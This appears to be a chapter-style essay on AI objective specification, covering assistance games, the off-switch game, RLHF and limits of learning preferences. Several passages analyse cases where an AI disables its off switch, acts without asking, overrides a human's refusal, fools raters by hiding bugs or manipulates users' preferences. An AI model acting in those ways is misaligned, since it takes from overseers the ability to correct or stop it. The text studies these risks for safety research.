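Coherent idealised values are possible, but nobody has shown that they exist or that each person has only one set of them. Developers have to work with partial descriptions of values in any case, so they need to know how much worse the results are when a description leaves something out.

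### The cost of leaving something out

Suppose people care about two things, x and y, and the total value is √x + √y. The square roots mean that each extra unit of something adds less than the one before. Resources are limited, so x + y = 10. A designer who can measure only x tells a machine to maximise x:

| x | y | √x + √y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

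If the world starts at x = 1, the machine first improves the total from 4 to 4.47, but then carries on until the total falls to 3.16, which is worse than at the start. The designer's measure improves throughout, so the designer could not tell from it when to stop the machine.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies this problem with any number of valued things. It assumes that more of each is better, that resources limit the total and that the machine's objective leaves at least one out. If the machine's efforts settle on a final state of the world, everything left out ends up at its lowest possible level, because until then the machine can still reduce it to increase the things its objective includes.

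They also identify when the damage has no limit. The main condition is roughly that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. This tends to hold when each extra unit of a thing adds less value, or uses more resources, than the one before. The machine can then push total value below any level, provided that something left out of its objective can fall far enough. In the square-root example, y can't fall below zero, so the damage stops at 3.16.

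Their example is a system that recommends posts to a website's users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the variety of content and the wellbeing of the community. They include only the first two in the objective, because revenue is easy to measure and wellbeing is very hard to measure. In the model, users benefit at first but later end up worse off than at the start, and this happens whichever two of the four the designers include.

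But leaving something out doesn't always do harm. If the total value were x + y instead of √x + √y, it would be 10 however the machine divided the resources, so the designer could ignore y without losing any value. The harm in the other cases depends on x being a poor substitute for y.

A rough description may also be much better than an incomplete one. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports an objection by Neth that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only objectives that leave out something people value. An objective could instead include everything people value but in a simplified form. Suppose our designer includes y but gives it half its proper weight, so that the machine maximises √x + ½√y. It will choose x = 8 and y = 2, for a true value of 4.24. This is 5% below the best possible value, whereas leaving y out loses 29%. A utility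 function that weighed health against friendship only approximately might therefore do fairly well, as long as it included both.

Cross and colleagues show that an objective can be nearly right and still disastrous if its errors are of another kind. In their example, an agent controls two railway switches, which together have four possible settings:

| Outcome | Value to people | Value to the agent |
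|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

The agent is right about three of the four outcomes, but it will choose the crash because an optimiser picks the outcome with the highest number. Halving the weight of y only moved the machine's choice from x = 5 to x = 8, whereas this error moves it from the best outcome to the worst. Cross and colleagues prove that in any finite world where people think some outcomes are better than others and none is perfect, one badly misjudged outcome is enough for a catastrophe of this kind. They prove only that such objectives exist, not how often training would produce one. A designer could check the four railway outcomes by hand, but not the more than a billion possible settings of 30 switches.

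## Can a machine learn its objective from people?

The agent in the railway example treated its numbers as the truth. If it had treated them as estimates of what people want, it could have asked somebody before turning both trains. Russell wants machines to have this kind of doubt about their objectives. He proposed three principles in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), which *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* restates:

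1. The machine has only one objective, to satisfy human preferences as fully as it can.
2. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are.
3. What people do is its ultimate source of evidence about them.

In Russell's account of the third principle, a machine can learn from people's choices and also from their requests, orders and permissions, the things they make and what they leave alone.

The second principle departs furthest from earlier practice. Since the 1980s, AI researchers have designed machines that are uncertain about the state of the world and about the effects of their actions, but they mostly kept assuming that the machine knows its objective. Russell finds this odd. A program that recommends medical treatments can't know at the start how a particular patient weighs a longer life against a more comfortable one.

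### From watching people to helping them

Russell had proposed part of the idea, inverse reinforcement learning, in 1998. This method starts with behaviour and looks for a reward function that the behaviour maximises. If a driver takes a road that is ten minutes slower to avoid a $5 toll, and she is choosing well, then ten minutes of her time are worth less than $5 to her. Observing more of her choices narrows down her reward function, though many different functions will still fit.

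Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, described machines that start with many possible utility functions instead of one. The designer specifies what counts as evidence for each function. The machine evaluates an action by its expected utility under each function, weighted by how probable the evidence makes that function. Dewey's proposal works for any kind of evidence, so it doesn't settle how a machine should learn from a person who is in the same room and knows that the machine is learning.

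Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identify two problems with watching people and copying their reward functions. A robot that watches someone make coffee in the morning might learn to want coffee itself, when it should learn that the person wants coffee. This is easy to fix by making the person's reward the robot's objective. The second problem is that inverse reinforcement learning assumes the person is doing the task as efficiently as possible, which is often a bad way to teach it. A good teacher would explain the steps, point out the spare coffee and let the robot try.

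They therefore model the situation as a game with two players, now usually called an assistance game:

- Chance picks a starting state of the world, s, and a parameter, θ, which stands for the person's preferences. Both players know the probabilities, but only the person sees θ.
- At each step, both players see the current state and choose an action.
- Both players get the same reward, R(s, person's action, robot's action; θ). The robot sees what the person did, but not how large the reward was.
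- The state changes, and the next step begins.

Both players try to maximise the expected sum of these rewards. The robot can increase that sum only by finding out what the person wants, and the person has a reason to help. The robot's learning and the person's teaching therefore follow from the shared goal and don't have to be programmed.

In one example, a person and a robot make office supplies. The person values a paperclip at 49 cents and a staple at 51 cents. The robot knows only that the two values add up to a dollar. The person goes first and can make two items. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

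A person who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth $1.02. The robot would conclude that staples are worth more, perhaps a lot more, and make 90 of them, worth $45.90. If the person instead makes one of each item, worth $1.00 in total, the robot concludes that the two values are about equal and makes 50 of each, worth $50. The person's own items are then worth 2 cents less, but the robot's are worth $4.10 more.

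Making two staples leads to a total worth 92 times the value of a staple, while making one staple and one paperclip leads to a total worth $51. Making one of each is therefore better than making two staples whenever a staple is worth less than 51/92 of a dollar, or about 55 cents, and the same threshold applies to paperclips. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to teach instead of doing the task in the usual way. A robot that assumed these users were doing the task as usual would misread their demonstrations.

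### The off-switch game

An assistance game with a single decision is enough to examine whether a machine would let someone switch it off. Suppose a robot is considering clearing out a man's attic. He knows what the boxes mean to him, but the robot knows only that clearing the attic is worth between −40 and 60 to him, with every value equally likely. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the robot three options. It can act at once, perhaps after disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce its plan and wait for the man to let it go ahead or switch it off.

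There is a 60% chance that clearing the attic is good for the man, in which case it is worth 30 on average. There is a 40% chance that it is bad for him, in which case it is worth −20 on average. If he always chooses correctly, the options compare as follows:

| | If clearing is good (60%) | If clearing is bad (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 30 | −20 | 10 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
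| Let the man decide | 30 | 0 | 18 |

The robot does best by letting him decide. It gains 8 over acting at once, because he prevents a harm that has a 40% chance of happening and averages 20 when it does.

Now suppose another robot is certain that clearing the attic is worth exactly 10. It also expects 10 from acting at once, but it can't gain by waiting. If there is any chance that the man will press the switch by mistake, it expects to lose by waiting, so it has a reason to disable the switch even if nobody gave it a desire to survive.

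The uncertain robot behaves differently only because it can learn more about the objective. As Russell points out, a machine that will never get more evidence about an objective can replace all the possibilities with their average. If the man were unreachable, the first robot would treat the attic as worth 10 and clear it, as the second would.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the result doesn't depend on these numbers. If the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, and the person always chooses correctly, then letting the person decide has strictly higher expected utility than either alternative, so a robot that maximises expected utility defers. This is a case of a standard result in decision theory, that free information never lowers the expected utility of a rational agent who can use it.

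The result changes if the man makes mistakes. Suppose he makes the wrong choice at random with probability e, however much is at stake. When he chooses correctly the expected value is 18. When he always chooses wrongly, he stops every good action and allows every bad one, for an expected value of 0.4 × (−20) = −8. So letting him decide is worth:

18 × (1 − e) − 8 × e = 18 − 26e

Waiting is worth more than 10 as long as e is below 8/26, or about 0.31. If he is wrong one time in ten, waiting is worth 15.4, so the robot still asks him, but if he is wrong four times in ten, it is worth only 7.6, and the robot clears the attic without asking.

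The robot's tolerance for the man's mistakes depends heavily on how sure it is that clearing the attic is good. Suppose it thinks the value is between −10 and 90. The range is as wide as before, but the robot is now 90% sure. Acting at once is worth 40 and letting the man decide is worth 40.5 − 41e, so the robot asks him only if he makes mistakes less than about 1.2% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think that ignoring people can be right in such cases, just as a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

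Real people probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. To allow for this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a person who lets an action worth U go ahead with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. If β is 10, the person allows an action worth −5 about 38% of the time, but an action worth −40 less than 2% of the time. When the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from letting the person decide is:

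gain = σ² × responsiveness − |μ| × probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess

Responsiveness is the average amount by which the chance that a plan is permitted rises for each extra unit of the plan's value. If lightning sometimes trips the switch, responsiveness is zero, because lightning is equally likely to stop good and bad plans. The robot can then only lose by leaving the switch exposed. It has a reason to leave the switch exposed only if whoever presses it tends to judge plans better than the robot does.

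Making machines as uncertain as possible for the sake of safety would make them less useful. The man's robot could also mow the lawn or paint the kitchen, and if it ignored its evidence about what he likes, it wouldn't know which job to propose. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched its evidence, and that exaggerating the uncertainty did more damage when the robot had more actions to choose from.

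Other researchers have since relaxed the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) shows how to calculate the robot's best option for any belief and any pattern of mistakes, not just bell curves. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) allows for a person who can't compare some of the options, and finds that the person has no incentive to lie to the robot. The basic model still has one decision and one source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot might disable its switch if it could learn what the man wants in some other way.

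### Learning from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the most widely used way of learning an objective from people, is simpler than an assistance game. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) aimed to train agents for tasks that people can recognise but can't easily define or demonstrate, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip. The researchers showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which was better. One neural network learned from the answers to predict a reward, while another learned behaviour that would earn it. People needed about an hour to teach the backflip.

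The method needs a rule that connects rewards with choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two clips, the rule is:

probability of choosing A = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Developers of language models use the same formula for written answers. If answer A has a reward of 2 and answer B has a reward of 1, the probability that a person chooses A is 2.72/(2.72 + 1), or about 73%. The developers work backwards from people's choices to estimate the rewards. If 73 people out of 100 prefer A, the rewards that fit best are about 1 apart, and if 95 out of 100 prefer A, they are about 3 apart. Only the difference matters, so rewards of 12 and 11 would predict the same choices as 2 and 1. Chess ratings work similarly, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win.

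With enough comparisons, the network can also estimate rewards for answers that nobody has compared. But the rewards measure how reliably people choose one answer over another, which isn't always how much they care. If nearly everyone slightly prefers an answer without a spelling mistake, the formula gives it a large advantage. People also make mistakes even when one option is obviously better. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that 10% of choices were random, so the predicted probability of someone choosing either option could never go above 95%.

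Their participants could also say that two clips were equally good or that they couldn't compare them. The researchers counted a tie as half a choice for each clip but left out the pairs people couldn't compare. The fitted rewards therefore contain no record of preferential gaps. If someone couldn't compare law with music, a reward function fitted to their other answers would still rank the two.

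Christiano and colleagues describe their method as a special case of an assistance game in which the person can only state preferences. In a full assistance game, the person also acts, and the robot can learn from everything they do. The robot also keeps learning while it helps. Chatbot developers, by contrast, usually collect comparisons before release, often from people who will never use the chatbot.

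Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, argue that this difference affects whether a system asks questions. Suppose a user asks for "the report on Jordan", and the system estimates a 60% chance that she means the country and a 40% chance that she means a colleague. The right report is worth 10 to her and the wrong one nothing, and having to answer a question reduces that value by 1. Guessing the country has an expected value of 6 and asking first has a value of 9, so a system in an assistance game would ask. But the people who compare a chatbot's answers usually judge one reply at a time, and they may prefer a finished report to a question. The formula doesn't make this problem unavoidable, since people can compare whole conversations instead, and some researchers have trained systems that way.

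Laidlaw and colleagues also worry about deception. A system trained on people's ratings can gain by fooling them, for example by hiding a bug in a program. In an assistance game, the reward depends on whether the program works, so the system gains nothing by fooling the user. This is an advantage in theory, but developers can use it only if they can check whether the program works without relying on the user's opinion.

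### Building houses in Minecraft

Until recently, researchers had solved only tiny assistance games. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues found a much faster way to calculate the best strategies, which also let them drop the assumption that the person is perfectly rational. But experiments still had fewer than 20 possible goals until Laidlaw and colleagues built a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

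The game takes place in a version of Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, and each cell is empty or contains one of nine kinds of block. A person sees the plan of a house as a transparent outline and starts to build it. The assistant can see what the person builds but not the plan. Both players gain a point whenever either places or removes a block correctly, and lose one for each mistake.

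A standard reinforcement learning method failed at this. Early in training, nearly every block the assistant placed was wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly. The researchers warn that this could be dangerous because, unlike a shared reward, it might give the assistant an incentive to stop the person from placing blocks so that it could place them itself.

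Their own method, AssistanceZero, adapts AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go by looking ahead. Looking ahead in chess requires only the rules, but here the assistant also has to guess the plan and what the person will do next, so the researchers trained a neural network to predict both. For every cell, the network estimates the probability of each kind of block. The assistant then simulates possible sequences of moves and picks one that does well on average across the houses the person might want.

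Training took far more games than people could play, so the researchers needed simulated people. They recorded five volunteers building houses in 18 sessions and compared several ways of simulating them. Simulated builders that simply maximised their reward finished about 96% of a house in five minutes, while real people finished 42%. Training with these builders also produced the worst assistants. The best simulated builders imitated the recordings and did some planning. So at least in this game, a machine learned to help people better when its designers didn't assume that people are ideally rational.

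The researchers tested the assistant on houses that it hadn't seen in training. They compared it with a second assistant that learned by imitating an expert human helper, as language models do in an early stage of their training. The simulated builder's results were:

| | Blocks placed or removed by the builder | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 245 | none |
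| Assistant trained by imitation | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

With each assistant, the builder completed at least as much of the house as it did alone.

Sixteen people then played the game. Each practised building a house, then built it four more times: alone, with each of the two assistants and with an expert human helper, in varying order. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 on average, the imitating assistant's at 1.7 and the human expert's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. The way AssistanceZero responded to corrections impressed several of them. If it had built the walls too high and the person removed one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

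These results are good evidence that a machine can plan well while uncertain which of an enormous number of possible goals is the right one. They are weaker evidence that a machine can learn human values. The researchers decided in advance that the person wanted a house and each correct block was worth one point, so the assistant only had to work out which house it was. It could not have discovered that someone would rather build the house without help. The researchers also didn't test AssistanceZero against an assistant trained on human comparisons, because people find it hard to judge single moves such as a step to the left.

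Laidlaw and colleagues suggest extending the method to language models. Developers would write descriptions of many tasks. For each task, one model would play a user who knows the description, and a second model, the assistant, would learn to help without seeing it. A third would judge whether the conversation had achieved the task. For programming, the hidden goal could be a set of tests that the finished code must pass. The assistant would then have a reason to look for bugs that the user hadn't noticed. It could still learn to fool the judge, so the protection against deception depends on how good the judge is.

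Two papers from July 2026 develop the theory. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* gives efficient methods for a person and an assistant to each learn a nearly optimal strategy through repeated interaction. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* studies robots that treat a person's actions as deliberate signals, as in the paperclips and staples example. These robots respond more strongly to what the person does, which gives the person more control and makes the robots less prone to overconfidence.

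Some researchers think assistance games have little to do with modern AI, which relies on training large neural networks. Others reply that the two can be combined, because an assistance game specifies what a machine should do and training is a way to get the machine to do it. AssistanceZero supports this reply, since its assistant is a trained neural network. But the sceptics are right that today's chatbots came from a different line of work. In his 2024 talk, Russell said that nobody should yet throw away their chatbot for an assistance-game system.

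### A fixed aim with unknown contents

A machine in an assistance game still maximises expected utility. The attic robot gives a utility of 60 to "the attic is empty and he thought the boxes were junk" and −40 to "the attic is empty and he treasured them". Each outcome includes what the man wants, just as outcomes include the weather in Savage's umbrella example, and the robot assigns probabilities to what he might want. Its preferences can satisfy all four axioms.

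The robot also has a fixed final goal, which is to satisfy this man's preferences. However much it learns about him, it won't start to serve his neighbour instead. If Bostrom is right that most intelligent agents will protect their final goals, we should expect the robot to protect this one. It can still change its estimate of what the goal requires. The designer leaves those requirements open, and the man's actual preferences determine them.

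The design claim therefore holds in a weaker form. A designer still writes down an objective for the machine to optimise, but the objective refers to somebody's preferences instead of listing them. The designer also has to decide whose preferences count, what those preferences might be and how they affect behaviour. Later evidence cannot correct some mistakes in the last two decisions. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that an assistance game normally allows for doubt about which utility function a person has, but not about whether they have one at all.

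Utility theory doesn't favour Russell's design over others. As with the reversed hospital, putting a minus sign in front of the reward leaves the robot's preferences consistent, and it will study the man just as carefully in order to frustrate him. Russell prefers the helpful version because people have interests and machines built to serve people should do so. An assistance game also leaves no room for the robot to judge the man's own goals pointless, as Wright and Sparks want machines to do. If he wants the sand on Boracay counted, the robot will set about counting it, though unlike Bostrom's sand-counter it will stop when he loses interest.

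## Where does learning an objective from people fall short?

A machine that learns from people's behaviour has to assume something about how their preferences lead to their actions. If it assumes that people always choose well, it will mistake their errors for wishes. The attic robot allowed for a man who sometimes pressed the wrong button, but its designers had to tell it how often. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a machine can't also learn this from behaviour alone, however much it observes.

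### Three explanations of a cup of tea

Suppose Priya always takes tea when she could have had coffee. Armstrong and Mindermann divide any explanation of behaviour into a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a "planner", which is whatever turns those wants into actions. At least three combinations fit Priya:

| | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
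| Rational tea-lover | 1 | 0 | picks the drink with the higher reward |
| Perfectly irrational coffee-lover | −1 | 0 | picks the drink with the lower reward |
| Creature of habit | 0 | 0 | picks tea whatever the rewards are |

All three predict tea every time. But a machine built to please Priya should bring her tea if she loves tea and coffee if she loves coffee, and it could bring either if she acts out of habit.

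Watching Priya for longer doesn't help. If the price of tea goes up by $1 and she still buys it, she could be a rational tea-lover who thinks tea is worth the extra dollar. She could also be an irrational coffee-lover who always picks what she likes less, and who dislikes tea by more than she enjoys losing a dollar. Asking her doesn't help either, because saying she loves tea is another action, and someone who always acts against her own wishes would say it too. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the problem remains even if the machine knows in advance what the person would do in every possible situation, because for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function.

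The machine can't guarantee a small loss by acting cautiously either. Whatever it does, there is a possible reward function under which its loss is at least half the largest loss that any course of action could cause.

Scientists often have several theories that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Nobody takes the irrational coffee-lover seriously, so it seems that a preference for simplicity should rule her out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue as follows:

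1. Any explanation that fits Priya must contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program that does this.
2. To get the creature of habit, we take that program and add a line that sets every reward to 0. To get the rational tea-lover, we add a line that gives a reward of 1 to whatever she does.
3. To get the irrational coffee-lover, we put a minus sign in front of the tea-lover's rewards and another in front of her planner.
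4. So all three explanations are about as simple as an explanation of Priya can be.

A realistic explanation would probably be longer. If Priya once puts salt in her tea by mistake, step 2, which treats her as a rational tea-lover, implies that she wanted salt. To avoid this, the explanation has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how large each of her biases is. In an experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A full account of one person would need many details like this.

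Armstrong and Mindermann admit they haven't proved that the realistic explanation is longer. They support the claim with evidence that people disagree, both between and within cultures, about what is irrational. But the argument about minus signs doesn't depend on that claim, because whichever explanation of Priya is right, its opposite is almost exactly as simple.

### Assuming that people think for a purpose

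People regularly guess what others want, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these "normative assumptions" and hope researchers can find a small set that would let a machine learn the rest.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest resource rationality, the idea that many apparent errors come from a sensible use of limited time, memory and attention. A habit saves planning, for example, so Priya's habit of ordering tea suggests that tea has suited her in the past. The irrational coffee-lover becomes very unlikely, because finding the worst option takes as much thought as finding the best, and she would have no reason to make the effort. On this view, the salt was a slip. A machine could also give more weight to choices people make after long thought.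 Researchers have used models of this kind to infer people's goals from failed plans.

Resource rationality seems a good way to narrow the possible explanations of behaviour, but it doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann. It is itself a normative assumption, because nobody could establish from behaviour alone that people think in order to get what they want. The assumption is safe in the tea example but harder to apply to someone who smokes after every meal. She might be saving effort, enjoying herself or failing to do what she most wants.

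Evidence about what happens inside a person's brain could also help us infer their objective. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have decided from his confident manner that his hand is better. If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code to see whether it used the cards or Bob's manner. But we would have to know that a variable called "cards" stood for the cards, and nobody has labelled the parts of a human brain in this way.

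The difficulty with Priya comes from having to learn her preferences, and it can arise even if her preferences for drinks satisfy every axiom. If the designers already knew her preferences, they wouldn't need to choose between the three explanations.

### When help changes what a person wants

Assistance games usually assume that a person's preferences stay the same while the machine learns them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, the machine's actions can change the person's reward function as well as the rest of the world. An action can then be good according to the person's old reward function and bad according to the new one.

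Their main example is Bob, who uses a system that can show him conspiracy theories. At first Bob hates them and would give each showing a score of −100. But seeing one turns him into a believer, who would score each showing at +100. Suppose that a day without conspiracy theories scores 0 and that the system plans three days ahead:

| Whose wishes the system serves | Never show them | Show them every day |
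|---|---|---|
| Bob's on each day | 0 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Bob's on the last day | 0 | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 |
| Bob's at the start | 0 | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 |

A system that serves the wishes Bob has each day converts him, because it trades one bad day for two good ones. A system that serves the wishes he has on the last day has a stronger incentive to convert him, because his original objection never counts. It would do so even if it planned only one day ahead. A system that serves the wishes he has at the start does not convert him.

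A machine that always serves people's initial wishes would hold them to those wishes even after they change their minds. If Bob is a believer when he first uses the system, it will keep him one. If he loses interest on his own, it will win him back, whatever he wants by then. Carroll and colleagues call this "lock-in".

A machine that serves a person's initial wishes can also have an incentive to change them. In a case that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. His AI assistant encourages him until he becomes one, but then he hates it. The assistant keeps encouraging him because it still serves his original ambition.

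Carroll and colleagues think existing methods resemble some of these rules. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time come closest to serving the wishes people have each day. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is more like serving the wishes they have on the last day, because people judge an answer after reading it, and a system can get a better rating by flattering them or hiding information.

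Making a system plan less far ahead removes some of these incentives. Over two days, for example, converting Bob would score −100 + 100 = 0, so the system would gain nothing. But such a system has an incentive to offer clickbait, which gets more clicks today but loses people's trust later. A system that plans further ahead can take the lost trust into account.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either risks harmful influence or is too cautious to be much use. The most cautious one allows a plan only if every version of the person would think it at least as good as the machine doing nothing, which in Bob's case rules out everything except doing nothing.

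Suppose the same scores described a piano teacher and a boy who hates practising until he learns to play. Most people would approve of the teacher's influence and disapprove of the recommender's, so somebody has to judge which kinds of influence are legitimate, because the scores can't settle it. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that machines could make acceptable trade-offs here, since people help one another without a theory of changing selves.

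Carroll and colleagues use invented examples, which don't show how often real systems change people's preferences. But they assume that the machine already knows exactly how Bob's wishes will change, and it still has no single right answer, so the problem comes from utility theory and not from learning. The axioms apply to preferences at one time, and they don't settle which preferences should count when Bob's preferences on Monday conflict with his preferences on Wednesday.

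### Ebenezer and Sherlock

A person's preferences can also be stable but bad for him. Sparks and Wright describe Ebenezer, who neglects everything else for money but is consistent and knows what he is giving up. A machine that follows the economic model would check that he isn't deluded about what he wants and then help him get richer. An Aristotelian machine would take his real objective to be wealth, by which Sparks and Wright mean the right amount of money, handled in the right way and compatible with the other parts of a good life.

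Learning more about Ebenezer would not settle which machine is better, because both machines already model his preferences the same way. The economic machine helps him because its designers applied the permission claim to him, so this problem also comes from how they read utility theory.

Sparks and Wright distinguish working out a person's aims from helping with them. They think it may be reasonable to give Ebenezer complete authority over what his aims are, but not over how the machine assists him. Russell agrees in part, since he doesn't want machines that would help their owners harm other people.

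Sherlock is an addict who judges that he should stop taking a drug but keeps taking it, though no overwhelming desire forces him to. An economic machine has to decide which preference is really his. It might believe what he says and help him stop, or go by what he does and help him accept his drug use.

Some economists and philosophers would say that Sherlock has a first-order preference for the drug and a second-order preference not to want it. Sparks and Wright reply that this describes his conflict without favouring either side. He could become consistent by losing his desire for the drug or by no longer minding it, and the economic model gives the machine no reason to prefer the first. The Aristotelian machine has one because it takes Sherlock's considered judgement as his aim and attributes his behaviour to weakness of will.

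This is a convincing objection to a machine that goes only by choices. But to help Sherlock, a machine needs only a rule that considered judgements count for more than other behaviour, not a theory of the good life. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal to give extra weight to careful decisions would have a similar effect. Such a rule can go wrong. For example, a student may solemnly judge that she ought to study law, as her parents wish, but keep skipping lectures to play the clarinet. Her behaviour may be a better guide to what suits her than her judgement.

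Sparks and Wright raise several worries about their own answer, including that an Aristotelian machine might override people's voluntary choices. They reply that people's feelings are the main evidence about how human beings should live, so a machine trying to learn this could never simply ignore what people do or believe. However, they let it discount people who are obviously vicious or weak-willed, which makes human objections less useful as a check on the machine. If Ebenezer objects to what an ordinary assistance robot is doing, the robot has evidence that it is mistaken. But if the robot thinks he has bad aims, it will expect him to object, so his objection will give it little evidence of a mistake.

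The worry about paternalism is harder to answer, and Sparks and Wright admit that they don't fully answer it. Ebenezer may have a right to be wrong about his own good as long as he harms nobody else. Reasonable people also disagree about what a good life is, so a machine that acted on one account would impose it on everyone who held another. The machine could meddle even with people who behave well. Sparks and Wright describe a philanthropist called Carnegie who gives away large sums because he thinks he should, but hates doing it. An Aristotelian machine might try to train him to enjoy it.

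A more limited standard, based on John Stuart Mill, would have a machine defer to people about their own lives and refuse only to help them harm others. This standard would be much easier to defend, but the machine would still help Ebenezer get his money if he harmed only himself.

It is also unclear whether anybody could build such a machine. It would need evidence of what people choose and of how the things they choose contribute to a good life. Sparks and Wright acknowledge that the formal tools for this don't exist yet, but they don't think that is a reason not to try. Until the tools exist, designers would have to write in some account of the good life themselves, and they could make mistakes in it just as they can in a reward function.

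Sparks and Wright conclude only that designers should respect parts of human reasoning that the economic model may leave out. Sherlock's case supports this well, but Ebenezer's supports it only for people who would accept a machine overruling a competent adult about his own life.

### Asking less after learning more

Since a machine in an assistance game asks only in order to learn, it gains less by asking as it learns more. Suppose the attic robot always expects clearing the attic to be worth 10 on average, but the range of values it considers possible gets narrower:

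| Possible value of clearing the attic | Gain from asking a man who never errs | Rate of mistakes above which the robot stops asking |
|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 8 | 31% |
| −5 to 25 | 0.4 | 4% |
| 0 to 20 | 0 | 0% |

By the last row, the robot is sure that clearing the attic will do no harm, so the man's answer can't improve its decision. AI safety researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that if a machine has all the relevant information the person has, there is an optimal strategy in which the machine never asks.

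This would do harm mainly if the machine were wrong about what the person wanted, which it can be even when it is certain. Suppose the designers of the attic robot allowed for many possible resale values of the boxes but forgot that a man might treasure them. Each time he refuses to let the robot clear the attic, it has to treat his refusal as a mistake, because it can't consider the real reason. With further evidence, it becomes surer about the resale value and eventually stops asking.

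Even a machine that knows less than this may sometimes have a reason not to ask. In an example from Garber and colleagues, a machine has some code that will delete a person's unwanted files. Only the person knows which version of the operating system the computer has, and only the machine knows whether the code is old or new. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

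| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the machine always asks, a person with version 1.0 should refuse, because running the code would be worth −1 on average. A person with version 2.0 should agree, because it would be worth 2 on average. Always asking therefore has an expected value of 1. If the machine instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the expected value is 1.75. So the machine acts without asking half the time, even though both want the same thing and the person is perfectly rational.

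The machine could avoid this by telling the person which code it has. Garber and colleagues prove that a machine can always defer to a rational person if it can pass on everything it has observed. When it can pass on only some of its observations, they find cases where more communication makes the machine defer less. Giving the person more information can have the same effect.

### What the off-switch proof assumes

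Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot with the right kind of uncertainty will always defer to a person who chooses correctly. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that this result depends on assumptions that real machines may not satisfy. The machine must maximise expected utility and be certain that it will update its beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, and the person's answer must reveal what they really prefer.

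A machine built to follow Buchak's theory, which lets an agent give extra weight to bad outcomes, might refuse free information because it could be misleading. Exact updating is also too hard to compute in general, unless P equals NP, so real machines will have to approximate it. If a machine estimates that it might draw the wrong conclusion from an answer, not asking can sometimes be rational.

In Neth's example of a misleading answer, a robot called Rob may book an expensive hotel for its owner, Alice. Rob thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth any amount from −10 to 90 to her, so it is 90% sure that she wants it. Suppose Alice's answers are misleading 2% of the time, perhaps because she isn't honest with herself. If she says no, the probability that she wants the hotel falls to about 15.5%. Rob expects the booking to be worth 45 if she wants it and −5 if she doesn't, so the expected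 value of booking after she refuses is about 0.155 × 45 − 0.845 × 5 = 2.8. Not booking is worth 0, so Rob has no reason to obey her and books the hotel, even though it had no reason to avoid hearing her answer.

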